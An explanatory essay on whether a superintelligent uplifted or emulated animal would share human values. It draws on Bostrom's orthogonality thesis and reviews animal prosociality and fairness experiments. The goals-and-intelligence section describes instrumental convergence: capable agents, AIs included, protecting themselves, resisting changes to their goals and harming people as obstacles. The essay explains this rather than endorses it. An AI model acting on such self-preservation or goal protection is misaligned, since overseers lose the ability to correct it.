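# Would an enhanced animal mind share values that humans recognise as worthwhile?

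## What is an enhanced animal mind, and what is it being compared with?

An enhanced animal mind is one that starts from the brain and motives of a nonhuman animal and reaches or exceeds human intelligence, by whatever method. No such mind exists. The idea is a thought experiment about values: if a creature kept roughly the motives evolution gave it and became far cleverer than any person, what would it do with the world, and would humans find the result worthwhile?

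Suppose scientists scan a chimpanzee's brain in enough detail to run a computer simulation of how that particular brain works (a brain emulation, or upload). They then improve its memory, speed and reasoning until it is superintelligent, meaning far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. It then gains control of the future and decides what anyone builds, who lives, and where the planet's energy goes.

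The same story works with a dolphin or an octopus, both of which came up alongside the chimpanzee in a January 2026 online discussion of AI risk. But there is no reason to expect the same outcome from all three animals. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived perhaps six to eight million years ago. Humans and dolphins last shared an ancestor around 90 million years ago, and humans and octopuses well over 500 million years ago. Chimpanzees and dolphins also live in societies, while most octopuses live alone.

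### Uplift and its literature

Uplift is the older and narrower idea of raising an animal's intelligence by biological means, such as altered genes or selective breeding. It began in fiction. In H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist surgically reshapes animals into rough copies of people, who chant a Law against slipping back into animal ways. David Brin made the word popular with a series of novels that began in 1980, in which dolphins and chimpanzees have nearly the same civil rights as humans. According to VICE's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*, transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond biological limits, often cite Brin because his uplifted future is not a dystopia. Humans and animals live as equals in it, and each species contributes something of its own.

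George Dvorsky (2006), in *All Together Now*, argued that humanity may have a duty to actually uplift animals. He reasoned that technology that enhances people will also work on animals, and that some countries were starting to consider great apes as legal persons. He borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a just society fairly distributes "primary goods", the things that any rational person wants whatever else they want. Dvorsky argued that uplift will be one of these goods once the technology exists, so apes and other intelligent animals will have a claim to it. Because animals cannot consent to the procedure, he turned to Rawls's original position, in which the parties choose the rules of a society before they know who they will be in it.

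In *Should we enhance animals?*, the bioethicist Sarah Chan (2009) similarly concluded that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. *Animal Enhancement, Uplift or Augmentation?* (Gayozzo, 2021) lists three conditions in Chan's definition of animal enhancement: it increases natural functions or adds new ones, improves some aspect of the animal for human purposes, and lets the animal better fulfil its interests. The third condition raises a difficulty, because a procedure that makes an animal vastly more intelligent may also change its interests.

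Critics, too, have mostly argued about what humans may do. Hauskeller, in *Animals in Transhumanism*, objects that uplift aims at "the destruction of the animal as an animal" and denies it the freedom to live as the kind of creature it is. Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, considers a likelier case, monkeys that neuroscientists modify with human genes, and argues that a more human-like brain raises no problem of moral status unless the monkey becomes a self-conscious person. Pozzebon (2025), in *Ethical Issues as the Philosophical Debate on Animal Cognitive Enhancement Continues*, returns to the lack of consent and discusses what a world with near-human animals might be like.

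What the animal would want after enhancement is a separate question, and it is easy to assume an answer without noticing. Dvorsky writes that uplifted animals "stand to gain everything that we have come to value as a species", which presupposes that they would value it too. He also expects a "convergence of intelligences" in which biological heritage plays a very small part. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the enhanced mind began as a dolphin's or a person's. But this is a forecast, and anyone defending it would have to explain why becoming cleverer should change what a creature wants.

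Some kinds of uplift would make the question trivial. Gayozzo, drawing on Hauskeller, describes uplift as a way of turning animals into "ex-animals" in the image of human beings. If engineers write human values into a chimpanzee, it will obviously share them. The question is worth asking only if enhancement leaves the animal's own motives largely in place, at least at the start.

Dvorsky separates biological uplift from cultural uplift, which changes an animal's surroundings and upbringing but not its body. One of his examples is the Great Ape Trust in Iowa, which in 2005 moved eight bonobos into an 18-room house with a kitchen and snack machines, where they communicate through touch-screens with more than 250 symbols. These bonobos have ordinary brains, so they are not enhanced minds. But an enhanced animal would also have surroundings and an upbringing, and some of its values would presumably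 come from them.

The other big difference is power. Dvorsky imagines a dolphin delegate at the United Nations, who would be one of many members of a shared society. A superintelligent dolphin without equals would not need the agreement of others to get what it wanted.

### Goals and intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the main reason to doubt that a clever enough chimpanzee would work out for itself what is worth caring about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) formulated it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. When a chimpanzee strips a twig to fish for termites, stripping the twig is an instrumental goal and eating the termites is closer to a final one.

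Bostrom's argument relies heavily on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom similarly allows that there may be objective moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them, but an agent could be extremely intelligent in his sense and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

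The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. It would also hold if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive its beliefs gave it. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible, both as an idealised agent that nobody could build in practice and as a real physical system.

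The thesis has caveats, since a very dim creature may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The more important point for animals is that the thesis concerns possibility, so nobody can infer from it how likely a particular mind is to have a particular goal.

More intelligence does not guarantee that the chimpanzee will come to have human values or that it will lose whatever decent motives it began with. Bostrom thinks one can sometimes predict a superintelligence's motives from those it inherits. For example, an emulation of a human brain might keep some of that person's motives even after enhancement, although the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. He has human brains in mind, but the reasoning seems to apply just as well to an ape's.

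Almost any capable agent will pursue certain intermediate goals, whatever its final goals are, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent can do more for its final goals if it survives, so it has a reason to survive. It will also usually resist changes to those goals, because a later self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. A superintelligent chimpanzee, an enhanced human and a paperclip-making machine would therefore all protect themselves, but this would not show that they share any values. Humans often value their survival for its own sake, while a machine could protect itself only because doing so serves its other goals.

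This also matters for interpreting animal behaviour. A chimpanzee might back an ally in fights only because the ally helps it climb in rank. If it became superintelligent, it would find quicker ways to climb and would no longer have a reason to back the ally.

### The other minds in the comparison

Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical, down to the layers of the cortex and the types of neuron. An enhanced human starts inside that cluster, so it is the most favourable case in the comparison. It is still not a very safe case, because some humans have done great harm with power.

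The arbitrary optimizer, at the far end, is a very capable agent whose final goal has no particular connection with anything humans value. Bostrom's examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values. Such an agent could harm people without hating them, because they are in its way or useful as raw material.

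The evolved alien comes somewhere in between. In the 2012 paper, and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI could be far less human-like in its motives than a visitor from another planet. The alien presumably evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators, sex or offspring. If its species was social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free riders (those who benefit from cooperation without contributing), and even be vain about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake. Bostrom adds in the book that love, hate and pride are complex adaptations, and that recreating them in an AI would take deliberate and expensive effort. Petersen's restatement of the argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) shows how much it depends on what did and did not shape the mind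 in question.

An enhanced animal is closer to humans than the alien is. Natural selection shaped both, but the animal also shares ancestors with us and, in the chimpanzee's case, much of our brain anatomy. Evolution has therefore already produced some of the features that would be hard to build from scratch.

It is less clear how reassuring this is. Bostrom cautiously offers his list as a plausible guess, and it covers only the subjects that evolved motives are likely to be about, not what the creature would want for each one. A motive about offspring could belong to an elephant that nurses her calf for years or to a fish that eats part of its own brood. Some of the social motives also look worse in a creature with great power, since in-group loyalty in an all-powerful mind would be bad for everyone outside the group.

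It is also a mistake to assume that a superintelligent dolphin would love music or justice just because humans find them lovely. Bostrom illustrates this kind of mistake with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Covers of pulp magazines used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. The artist had not thought about the monster's mind.

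### One animal or a civilisation

If only one chimpanzee were uploaded, the outcome would depend on that individual's character. Chimpanzees differ in temperament, as people do, and if the scientists chose badly, nobody could correct the error. The animal's social motives also did not evolve for a situation in which it had no partner it needed to please and no reputation to lose.

An enhanced species with its own civilisation would have many members who had to live together, and presumably laws, trade and teaching that built up over generations. This could affect their values because, on Bostrom's account, agents sometimes change their own final goals in response to other agents. An agent that others do not trust misses out on good bargains, so it may have reason to make promise-keeping a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. It may also change its goals because others have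 preferences about what it wants. Both pressures depend on other agents whose cooperation is worth having, so a lone ruler would not face them.

The civilisation would not necessarily be safe for outsiders, because a society can be honest and warm among its own members and treat everyone else as prey. The animals in Brin's novels and Dvorsky's essay live in societies, so any optimism about them does not carry over to a single ape with absolute power.

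### What it means to share values

A disposition is an animal's stable tendency to feel or act in a certain way, whether or not the animal ever thinks about it. A value is something an agent seeks for its own sake and would still endorse on reflection. A raven that stays close to its mate has a disposition, but this doesn't establish that a superintelligent raven would reflect on that attachment and choose to keep it.

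"Sharing values" with humans can mean several things. In the strictest sense, two minds share values if they have the same ends and give them about the same weight. Two friends who both want a happy family and a free country above everything else come close. There is little reason to expect a chimpanzee to share human values in this sense, and it is doubtful how far humans share them with one another.

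A weaker sense requires only that they have some ends in common. A superintelligent chimpanzee that treasured its friends and its young would share values with us in this sense, even if it had no interest in mathematics, music or the lives of strangers. But the overlap would be unwelcome if the chimpanzee shared only an end that humans are not proud of, such as revenge.

Finally, a mind may have ends that humans don't hold but would judge worthwhile. Enhanced dolphins might spend their lives composing intricate patterns of echoes that humans hear only as clicks. People might still think it good that such patterns exist, much as someone bored by chess can grant that a chess player has a worthwhile life. They would not think the same of a universe of paperclips. This test is easier to pass than overlap in that the ends can be wholly foreign to us, but humans must also approve of them, so a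 taste for revenge would fail even if we shared it. The verdict also depends on which humans are judging and how long they have thought about it.

A mind could pass any of these tests and still care nothing for humans. Two families can both love their children above all else, yet neither would give up its last food for the other's child. A superintelligent chimpanzee might love its young as much as any human parent does and clear away human cities to make room for them, so a future without people could still contain real affection. A mind might also keep humans comfortable on a reserve, out of curiosity or habit, while filling the rest of the world with something that no human finds worthwhile. So when one animal helps or comforts another, it matters a lot whether the other is its offspring, a companion, a stranger, or a member of another species.

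## Do animals help one another when they gain nothing by it?

Prosocial behaviour is voluntary behaviour meant to benefit another individual. Animals often seem to show it, but their motives are hard to determine by observation. A crow that passes food to another may want its companion to eat, or may just want it to stop begging. Over the past two decades, researchers have therefore designed experiments in which an animal can feed or free a companion but gets no immediate reward for doing so. The companion is nearly always from the same group, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the animal would treat a stranger.

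### The group service experiment

In the group service experiment, an animal can feed the others in its group but not itself. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (Burkart and van Schaik, 2020) describes the version for monkeys. A board outside the cage has a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other, too far apart for one monkey to reach both. To feed the others, a monkey must pull the board close and hold it there until one of them takes the food, because the board rolls back as soon as the monkey lets go.

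*Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* (Horn, Scheer and colleagues, 2016) describes the bird version, which uses a seesaw connecting a board outside the aviary to a perch inside it. When a bird lands on the perch, its weight tips the board and food slides up to the wire mesh, but the food rolls away again when the bird leaves. During training, the food lies in front of the perch, so the birds feed themselves and learn how the seesaw works. In the test, it lies at the far end, where only a second bird can take it, and only while the first bird stays on the perch.

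A bird might land on the perch only because it likes sitting there, so the researchers also run sessions with no food on the board. The sight of food might also attract it, so in other sessions a fine net covers the food and no bird can eat it. A bird that lands more often in the test than in either control has presumably noticed when its landing feeds its companions. Only the last two of the five test sessions count, because by then every bird has had a chance to learn what landing does.

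The sessions with the net come last, when the birds may simply be bored. Horn and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by retesting their magpies later. The two groups still landed in 92% and 98% of the trials with food, compared with 12% and 20% of the trials without it.

### Results for birds and primates

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues ran the experiment with 72 birds from eight species of corvid, the family of crows, jays and magpies (*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, 2020). Two groups of azure-winged magpies delivered 98% and 64% of the available food. Carrion crows delivered 57%, jackdaws 33%, ravens 21% and rooks 2%.

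These percentages count only deliveries by birds that passed both controls, and only twelve birds did. One of the seven ravens made all the deliveries behind the ravens' 21%. In a group of New Caledonian crows that reached 70%, a juvenile made nearly all the deliveries, while a second group of only two birds made none. The rooks may be more generous than they appear, since only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus.

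Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, used the same seesaw with four species of parrot. African greys delivered food in 25% of trials, galahs in 78%, blue-headed macaws in 94% and eclectus parrots in 98%. For comparison, they cite primate rates of 60.9% for marmosets, 7.7% for macaques, 3.1% for capuchin monkeys and 2.0% for bonobos. The bonobo figure comes from Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, who also give an earlier rate of 12% for chimpanzees.

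The table adds how each species raises its young. In cooperative breeding, group members other than the parents help.

| Species | Food delivered to others | Cooperative breeder | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | 98% and 64% | Yes | Colonial |
| Carrion crow | 57% | Sometimes | Territorial |
| New Caledonian crow | 70% and 0% | Unknown, probably not | Territorial |
| Jackdaw | 33% | No | Colonial |
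| Raven | 21% | No | Territorial |
| Large-billed crow | 16% | No | Territorial |
| Rook | 2% | No | Colonial |
| Siberian jay | 0% and 0% | No | Territorial |
| Eclectus parrot | 98% | Yes | Territorial |
| Blue-headed macaw | 94% | No | Probably territorial |
| Galah | 78% | No | Colonial |
| African grey parrot | 25% | No | Territorial |
| Marmoset | 61% | Yes | – |
| Chimpanzee | 12% | No | – |
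| Macaque | 8% | No | – |
| Capuchin monkey | 3% | No | – |
| Bonobo | 2% | No | – |

Differences in procedure alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between eclectus parrots and bonobos, but smaller gaps mean much less. The parrot rates appear to include every bird, whereas the corvid rates leave out birds that failed a control. Leaving birds out can change the rates a lot. When Horn and colleagues counted every magpie in 2016, a group of five and a group of four reached 98% and 96%. The 2020 paper, which used the stricter count, gives 98% and 64% for groups of the same sizes.

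The scores also depend on which sessions are counted. African greys fed their companions in about nine trials out of ten in the first two sessions, but in only 25% of trials in the two sessions used for their score. When Brucks and colleagues tested them again after a break of some weeks, the rate was back up to 82.5%. The rates for marmosets, macaques and capuchins are averages over all sessions, so they are not quite comparable with the others.

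The parrots also had an incentive that the design was supposed to remove. Every sixth trial put food in front of the provider's perch, to keep the birds interested. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs worked out that stepping on the perch repeatedly brought the next of these trials sooner. Excluding those two eclectus parrots lowers the species' rate over all five sessions from 99% to 49%. This correction may be too large, because the quick birds gave the slower ones little chance to land. Even so, 98% is a poor measure of how much an eclectus parrot cares whether others eat.

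The monkey apparatus may also be harder to use than the bird one. Verspeek and colleagues tested a group of thirteen bonobos in a Belgian zoo, and a bonobo pulled the handle in 29% of the test trials. They usually let go before any bonobo had taken the grape, so only 8 of 350 trials ended in a delivery, all of them by an adolescent female and two juvenile males. Holding a weighted board in place takes some persistence, while a bird delivers food by sitting on a perch, which it does anyway.

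### Does the giver mean to give?

Researchers disagree about whether an animal must succeed in helping for its behaviour to count as prosocial. In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) require that the act be intentional and that it actually benefit someone else. Observers can see an actual benefit, so they don't have to guess what an animal was trying to do when it failed.

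Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, reply that the intention is enough. They point out that benefits are hard to determine too. A parent who buckles a protesting child into a car seat is surely helping, although the child would disagree. In many experiments on helping there is no benefit, because the experimenter dropped the object on purpose and only pretends to need it back. Both definitions exclude accidental help, but neither requires a selfless motive, since an animal can intend to feed a companion because it hopes for something in return.

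For an enhanced animal, the intention to help seems to matter more than the outcome, because an animal that helps others only by accident might, once it is cleverer, find a way to get what it wants without helping them.

Marmosets provide the best evidence so far that the giver has the receiver in mind. Burkart and van Schaik divided a cage so that pulling a board by its handle delivered food to a separate compartment. The marmosets pulled in 16% of trials when the compartment was empty and in 56% when half the group was in it. More marmosets were around the handle when the compartment was empty, so the excitement of company does not explain the difference.

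In a second group, the researchers timed 231 successful deliveries. In 79% of them, the marmoset let go of the board in the same second that its companion took the food. In a third test, with pairs of marmosets, the partner sometimes ignored the food. The more generous a marmoset had been towards that partner, the more it then looked at or went looking for the partner, as if something had gone wrong. Each test used only one group, but together they make it unlikely that the marmosets were pulling out of habit.

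### The same birds with tokens

Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies were both generous in the seesaw test but gave nothing in a different one. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* (2021), Horn, Zewald and colleagues trained seven crows and four magpies to swap tokens (bottle tops or plastic rings) for food. They then gave one bird ten tokens in a compartment where it could not reach the experimenter. Its companions next door could reach the experimenter but had no tokens. The bird could help them by pushing tokens through the mesh.

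The birds pushed three tokens through during the whole experiment, all in a control condition where no companion could have received them. Two landed in an empty compartment and one outside the aviary, each near the table where the swaps took place. The birds were probably trying to get the tokens closer to the table.

In the seesaw task, a bird only has to land, and it can watch the food slide towards a companion. In the token test, it must treat a worthless object as a stand-in for food, realise that another bird could use the object when it cannot do so itself, and pass it through a partition it has never used for this. The crows and magpies may have learned only that handing something to a person brings food, since they sometimes offered other objects when they had no token. Their companions also seemed not to understand the task, and mostly waited at the exchange table instead of begging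 from the bird with the tokens.

Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for ravens' failure to share. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (Massen, Lambert and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar test in which ravens hid about half of their tokens, as if saving them for later, but rarely passed any on. They may have known what the tokens were worth and kept them, although ravens also like to hide objects in general.

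Which parrot species helped more depended on the task. In an earlier token experiment, African greys passed tokens to partners who could use them, but blue-headed macaws did not. On the seesaw, the macaws delivered 94% of the food and the greys 25%. Passing or failing one of these tests may therefore not show whether a species is generous in general.

### The dispute over chimpanzees

This research has centred on chimpanzees because they and bonobos are our closest living relatives. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) gave 18 chimpanzees at two American sites a choice between two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but one also fed a familiar group member in the enclosure opposite or next door.

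If the choosers cared about the partner, they should have picked the generous option more often when a partner was there to get the food. In Louisiana they picked it 58% of the time with a partner and 56% of the time alone. In Texas the figure was 48% either way. None of the 18 individuals chose it significantly more often with a partner present. The side or tray holding the generous option affected their choices more than a partner's presence did.

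The chimpanzees may not have realised that they were feeding anyone else, although Silk and colleagues point out that they could see their partners eat and that partners sometimes begged. Verspeek and colleagues later checked understanding more directly in bonobos. They first let each bonobo reach the food on both sides, and kept only the seven that reliably chose the option with two pieces. With a partner on the other side, those seven chose the generous option in 53% of trials, against 49% when a panel blocked the partner's food. The bonobos evidently knew where the second piece was, but whether a partner could get it made little difference to their choices.

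The results differ when somebody visibly needs help. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that chimpanzees raised by humans picked up objects that their caregiver was reaching for and handed them over. The chimpanzees knew this person well and might have learned that helping brings rewards. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, therefore tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a human they hardly knew, alongside 36 human infants aged 18 months.

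In one experiment, one person took a stick from another and put it where only the chimpanzee could get it. When the person who had lost the stick reached for it in vain, 12 of 18 chimpanzees handed it over at least once, and 16 of 18 human infants did the same with a pen. Offering a reward did not change how often the chimpanzees or the infants helped. Chimpanzees that had helped once often kept helping even when they had to climb 2.5 metres to fetch the stick, but by then it made no difference whether the person was reaching for it.

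The third experiment matters most here because the one in need was another chimpanzee. A chain held shut the door to a room with food, and only the subject, in a separate room, could release the chain. When an unrelated companion was trying to get through that door, the nine subjects released the chain in 67% of trials early on and 89% by the end. In a control, the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain didn't help, and the rate fell from 56% to 39%. The helpers did not beg for a share of the food afterwards.

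So it looked as if chimpanzees would help but would not share food. In 2011 the psychologist Victoria Horner and her colleagues at Emory University challenged the claim about sharing. They had chimpanzees choose between two kinds of token to hand to the experimenter. One kind brought food for both the chooser and a partner, and the other brought food for the chooser alone. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Chimps Show Selfless Behaviors*, all seven adult females preferred the generous option. The food came in noisy paper, so the chooser could hardly miss that her partner was eating too. EarthSky adds that choosers were less generous to partners who begged persistently or spat water at them, so their generosity was probably not a response to pressure.

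Tomasello was not convinced. He told The New York Times (2011) that Horner's team had run the control sessions after the test sessions, so the chimpanzees might have tired of the generous option by then. He thought chimpanzees help others when it takes little effort but do not give up food so that others can have it.

Later experiments have had mixed results. The University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* describes two in which chimpanzees neither provided food to others nor spitefully withheld it. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2018) reports that mothers and their offspring made the generous choice 79% of the time when they lost nothing by it, but preferred feeding themselves to feeding only the other. Because these were close relatives, the result is limited evidence about generosity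 to companions in general.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from the tests. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews an experiment that gave a similar choice test to people, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Five-year-old children did not choose generously. Seven-year-olds did, but only when they got the better reward themselves, and the chimpanzees behaved much like them. Nobody concludes from this that five-year-olds are indifferent to other people, so an ape's failure on a choice test is weak evidence that it is indifferent to others.

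Chimpanzees are also more likely to help when asked. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool that the other needed. The chimpanzees handed over the tools mainly when their partner asked. In a food experiment that Kopp and colleagues describe, chimpanzees released more rewards to a partner that requested them.

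This fits most of the results fairly well. Chimpanzees often respond to a companion that is struggling or asking for help, but they seldom look for chances to benefit one that is doing neither. Their motives are less clear. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2014) warns that an animal may help to avoid conflict or to get something back later. An enhanced chimpanzee that kept this disposition might be kind to someone pleading in front of it but never consider people it could not see.

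Studies of captive chimpanzees may also miss the kinds of help that demand more of the helper. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) reports 18 cases in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast in which group members adopted orphaned youngsters. Adopting an orphan demands far more than giving up a piece of banana, so Tomasello's rule that chimpanzees help only when it takes little sacrifice can't be quite right.

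### Rats and mice

Rats will free a trapped companion. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues put one rat in a narrow tube with a door that only its cagemate, roaming outside, could open. Over several days most of the free rats learned to open the door, but they rarely did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both and usually left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

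The rival explanation is that the free rat wants a playmate. Ben-Ami Bartal's team tried to rule this out by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening it. But these rats had already learned that opening the door produced company. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues argued in 2014 that this earlier experience explains the result, because rats that had never been able to meet the freed companion did not learn to open the door in the same way. A wish for company is still a social motive, and humans value company too, but a rat with only that motive would have no reason to free a companion it would never meet.

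Other experiments test what a rat will give up to spare another rat pain. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a 2020 test with two levers that both delivered sugar pellets, one of which also gave a neighbouring rat an electric shock. Rats moved away from the harmful lever when the rewards were similar. This aversion weakened for a fairly small gain, when the harmful lever delivered three pellets and the harmless one delivered one. The reluctance to cause harm was real, though the rats may only have disliked their neighbour's distress.

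In two studies published in *Science* in February 2025, teams led by Li Zhang at the University of Southern California and Weizhe Hong at the University of California, Los Angeles, put an awake mouse together with an anaesthetised one. The awake mouse sniffed and groomed its companion, then concentrated on its face and mouth. In Zhang's experiments it often pulled out the companion's tongue, which helped to open the airway. Anaesthetised mice that received this treatment recovered sooner, and awake mice gave more of it to familiar mice than to strangers.

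A wish for contact explains this behaviour less well than it explains the opened door, because an unconscious mouse offers little social contact, although the awake mouse may be trying to get its companion back. It may also be reacting instinctively to an unresponsive body, with no idea that it is helping. In that case the behaviour would not count as prosocial under either definition above, even if it was useful.

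### Why do some species give more than others?

The cooperative breeding hypothesis is that species in which many group members raise the young evolve a general readiness to provide for others. Helpers have to notice chances to feed infants that are not their own, and the motive to feed them may extend to adults. The self-domestication hypothesis is that when evolution favours less aggressive animals, as breeders did with dogs, the animals become more tolerant of one another, and generosity follows as a by-product.

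Evidence from primates mostly supports the first hypothesis. Burkart and her colleagues compared 15 species, including humans, and found in 2014 that how much care infants received from animals other than their mother best predicted how much food a species delivered in the group service experiment. However, the only cooperative breeders in the sample were humans and one family of small South American monkeys, which includes the marmosets. These are only two lineages, and they could have become generous for some other reason.

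The adult bonobos that Verspeek and colleagues tested delivered nothing, and the group as a whole did worse than chimpanzees. This is a problem for the self-domestication hypothesis. Researchers often describe bonobos as more peaceful and tolerant than chimpanzees, and as the ape that domesticated itself, so the hypothesis predicts that they should be generous. The study tested only one group, and young bonobos have helped in other experiments, but the result is still far from the prediction.

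Results from corvids gave some support to both ideas. Horn and colleagues treated nesting in colonies as a sign of low aggression, since colonial birds must tolerate close neighbours. Males from colonial species landed on the perch more often than males from territorial ones, whichever species the researchers left out of the analysis. Females from cooperatively breeding species landed more often than other females, but when the researchers left out each of the eight species in turn, this difference held in only two cases. The sample included only two cooperatively breeding species.

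The parrot results make the pattern even less clear. Eclectus parrots, the only cooperative breeders among the four species, gave the most, but the statistical evidence for an effect was weak even before allowing for the birds that gamed the test. Unlike in the corvids, territorial species landed more than the colonial galahs. Blue-headed macaws delivered 94% of the food, although they breed neither cooperatively nor in colonies.

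Brucks and colleagues suggest that the macaws depend heavily on a few partners, and that animals give to those they rely on. Parrots of all four species did give more to birds they spent friendly time with. But about nine in ten of the macaws' deliveries went to a bird already waiting on the receiving perch, whereas every eclectus delivery came before a receiver had arrived. If cooperative breeding mainly produces unrequested help, the macaws are less of an exception than their total makes them seem.

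Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) write in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* that generosity rises with shared care of the young in both primates and birds. This seems too confident about birds, since the evidence comes from three cooperatively breeding species and only a few individuals. Some cooperative breeders, such as meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, have also failed other tests of generosity. Still, cooperative breeding explains generosity better overall than self-domestication does, mainly because of the results from marmosets and bonobos. The two processes could also work together, since helpers at a nest have to tolerate one another.

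### Closeness to humans

Species more closely related to humans were not more generous in these tests. Among the primates in the table, bonobos gave the least and chimpanzees delivered only 12% of the food, while marmosets, whose ancestors separated from ours around 40 million years ago, delivered 61%. Azure-winged magpies and three of the four parrot species gave more than the marmosets, although the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reports that the strongest evidence of generosity among primates comes from South American monkeys that are only distantly related to us and share the care of their young. Even among corvids, Horn and colleagues found that closely related species were hardly more alike in generosity than distantly related ones.

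Closeness to humans may matter more for kinds of help other than feeding. Chimpanzees fetch things for people and open doors for one another, which the feeding apparatus does not measure. But a brain like ours does not guarantee that an animal will want to see others fed. A bonobo chosen for enhancement because it resembles us might start with less of that desire than a magpie would.

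## Do animals object to unfair treatment?

A bonobo that does nothing to feed its companions might still mind when one of them gets better food. Inequity aversion is a negative response to an unequal division because it is unequal, whether one gets less or more than another. From early childhood, humans respond negatively to getting less. Most animal experiments also test responses to getting less, and nearly all of them build on one study of monkeys.

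### Cucumber and grapes

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught brown capuchin monkeys to trade. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by a mesh partition. Brosnan gave one of them a small rock and held out her palm. If the monkey returned the rock within a minute, it got some food, and then the other monkey had its turn. All the monkeys preferred grapes to cucumber, but they readily traded for cucumber when nothing better was around.

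The main experiment used five females, because males had not reacted to unequal pay in earlier trials. Each female went through four conditions:

- both monkeys traded for cucumber;
- the partner traded for a grape, while the subject traded for cucumber;
- the partner got a grape for nothing, while the subject still had to trade for cucumber;
- there was no partner, and Brosnan put a grape in the empty compartment each time before the subject traded for cucumber.

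When both monkeys got cucumber, they almost always traded the rock. When the partner traded for a grape, the monkey offered cucumber refused the trade in about 10 of 25 trials, according to Science News Explores' *No fair*. Some monkeys threw the rock or the cucumber out of the chamber. They refused most often when the partner got a grape without trading for it.

The condition without a partner was a problem for this interpretation, because the monkeys also refused more often when grapes piled up in the empty space beside them. Brosnan and de Waal replied that these refusals became rarer during a session, whereas refusals in front of a partner who received grapes became more common. But with only five monkeys, no result on their test for such trends could have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance.

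Refusing food is also an odd way to object to inequality, because it widens the gap. Critics cited by Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, point out that a monkey that throws away its cucumber ends up with nothing while its partner keeps the grape. This does not rule out a sense of unfairness, since people do the same. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, compare the monkeys to players of the impunity game, in which one person divides some money and a second can turn down the share offered, but the first keeps their own share regardless. People often turn down unfair offers in this game.

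### Which species refuse?

Researchers have since reported similar responses in chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets, tamarins, dogs, wolves, rats, mice, carrion crows, ravens and a species of cockatoo. Orangutans, gorillas, squirrel monkeys, keas (a New Zealand parrot) and cleaner fish did not respond. Capuchins and several species on the first list, including chimpanzees, have also failed to respond in some experiments.

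In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, Brosnan (2023) observes that species that often cooperate with non-relatives are more likely to refuse unequal rewards than species that seldom do. Brosnan proposes that an animal that notices when a partner takes too much can leave and find a better one. It may lose some food in the short run, but it avoids falling behind its rivals.

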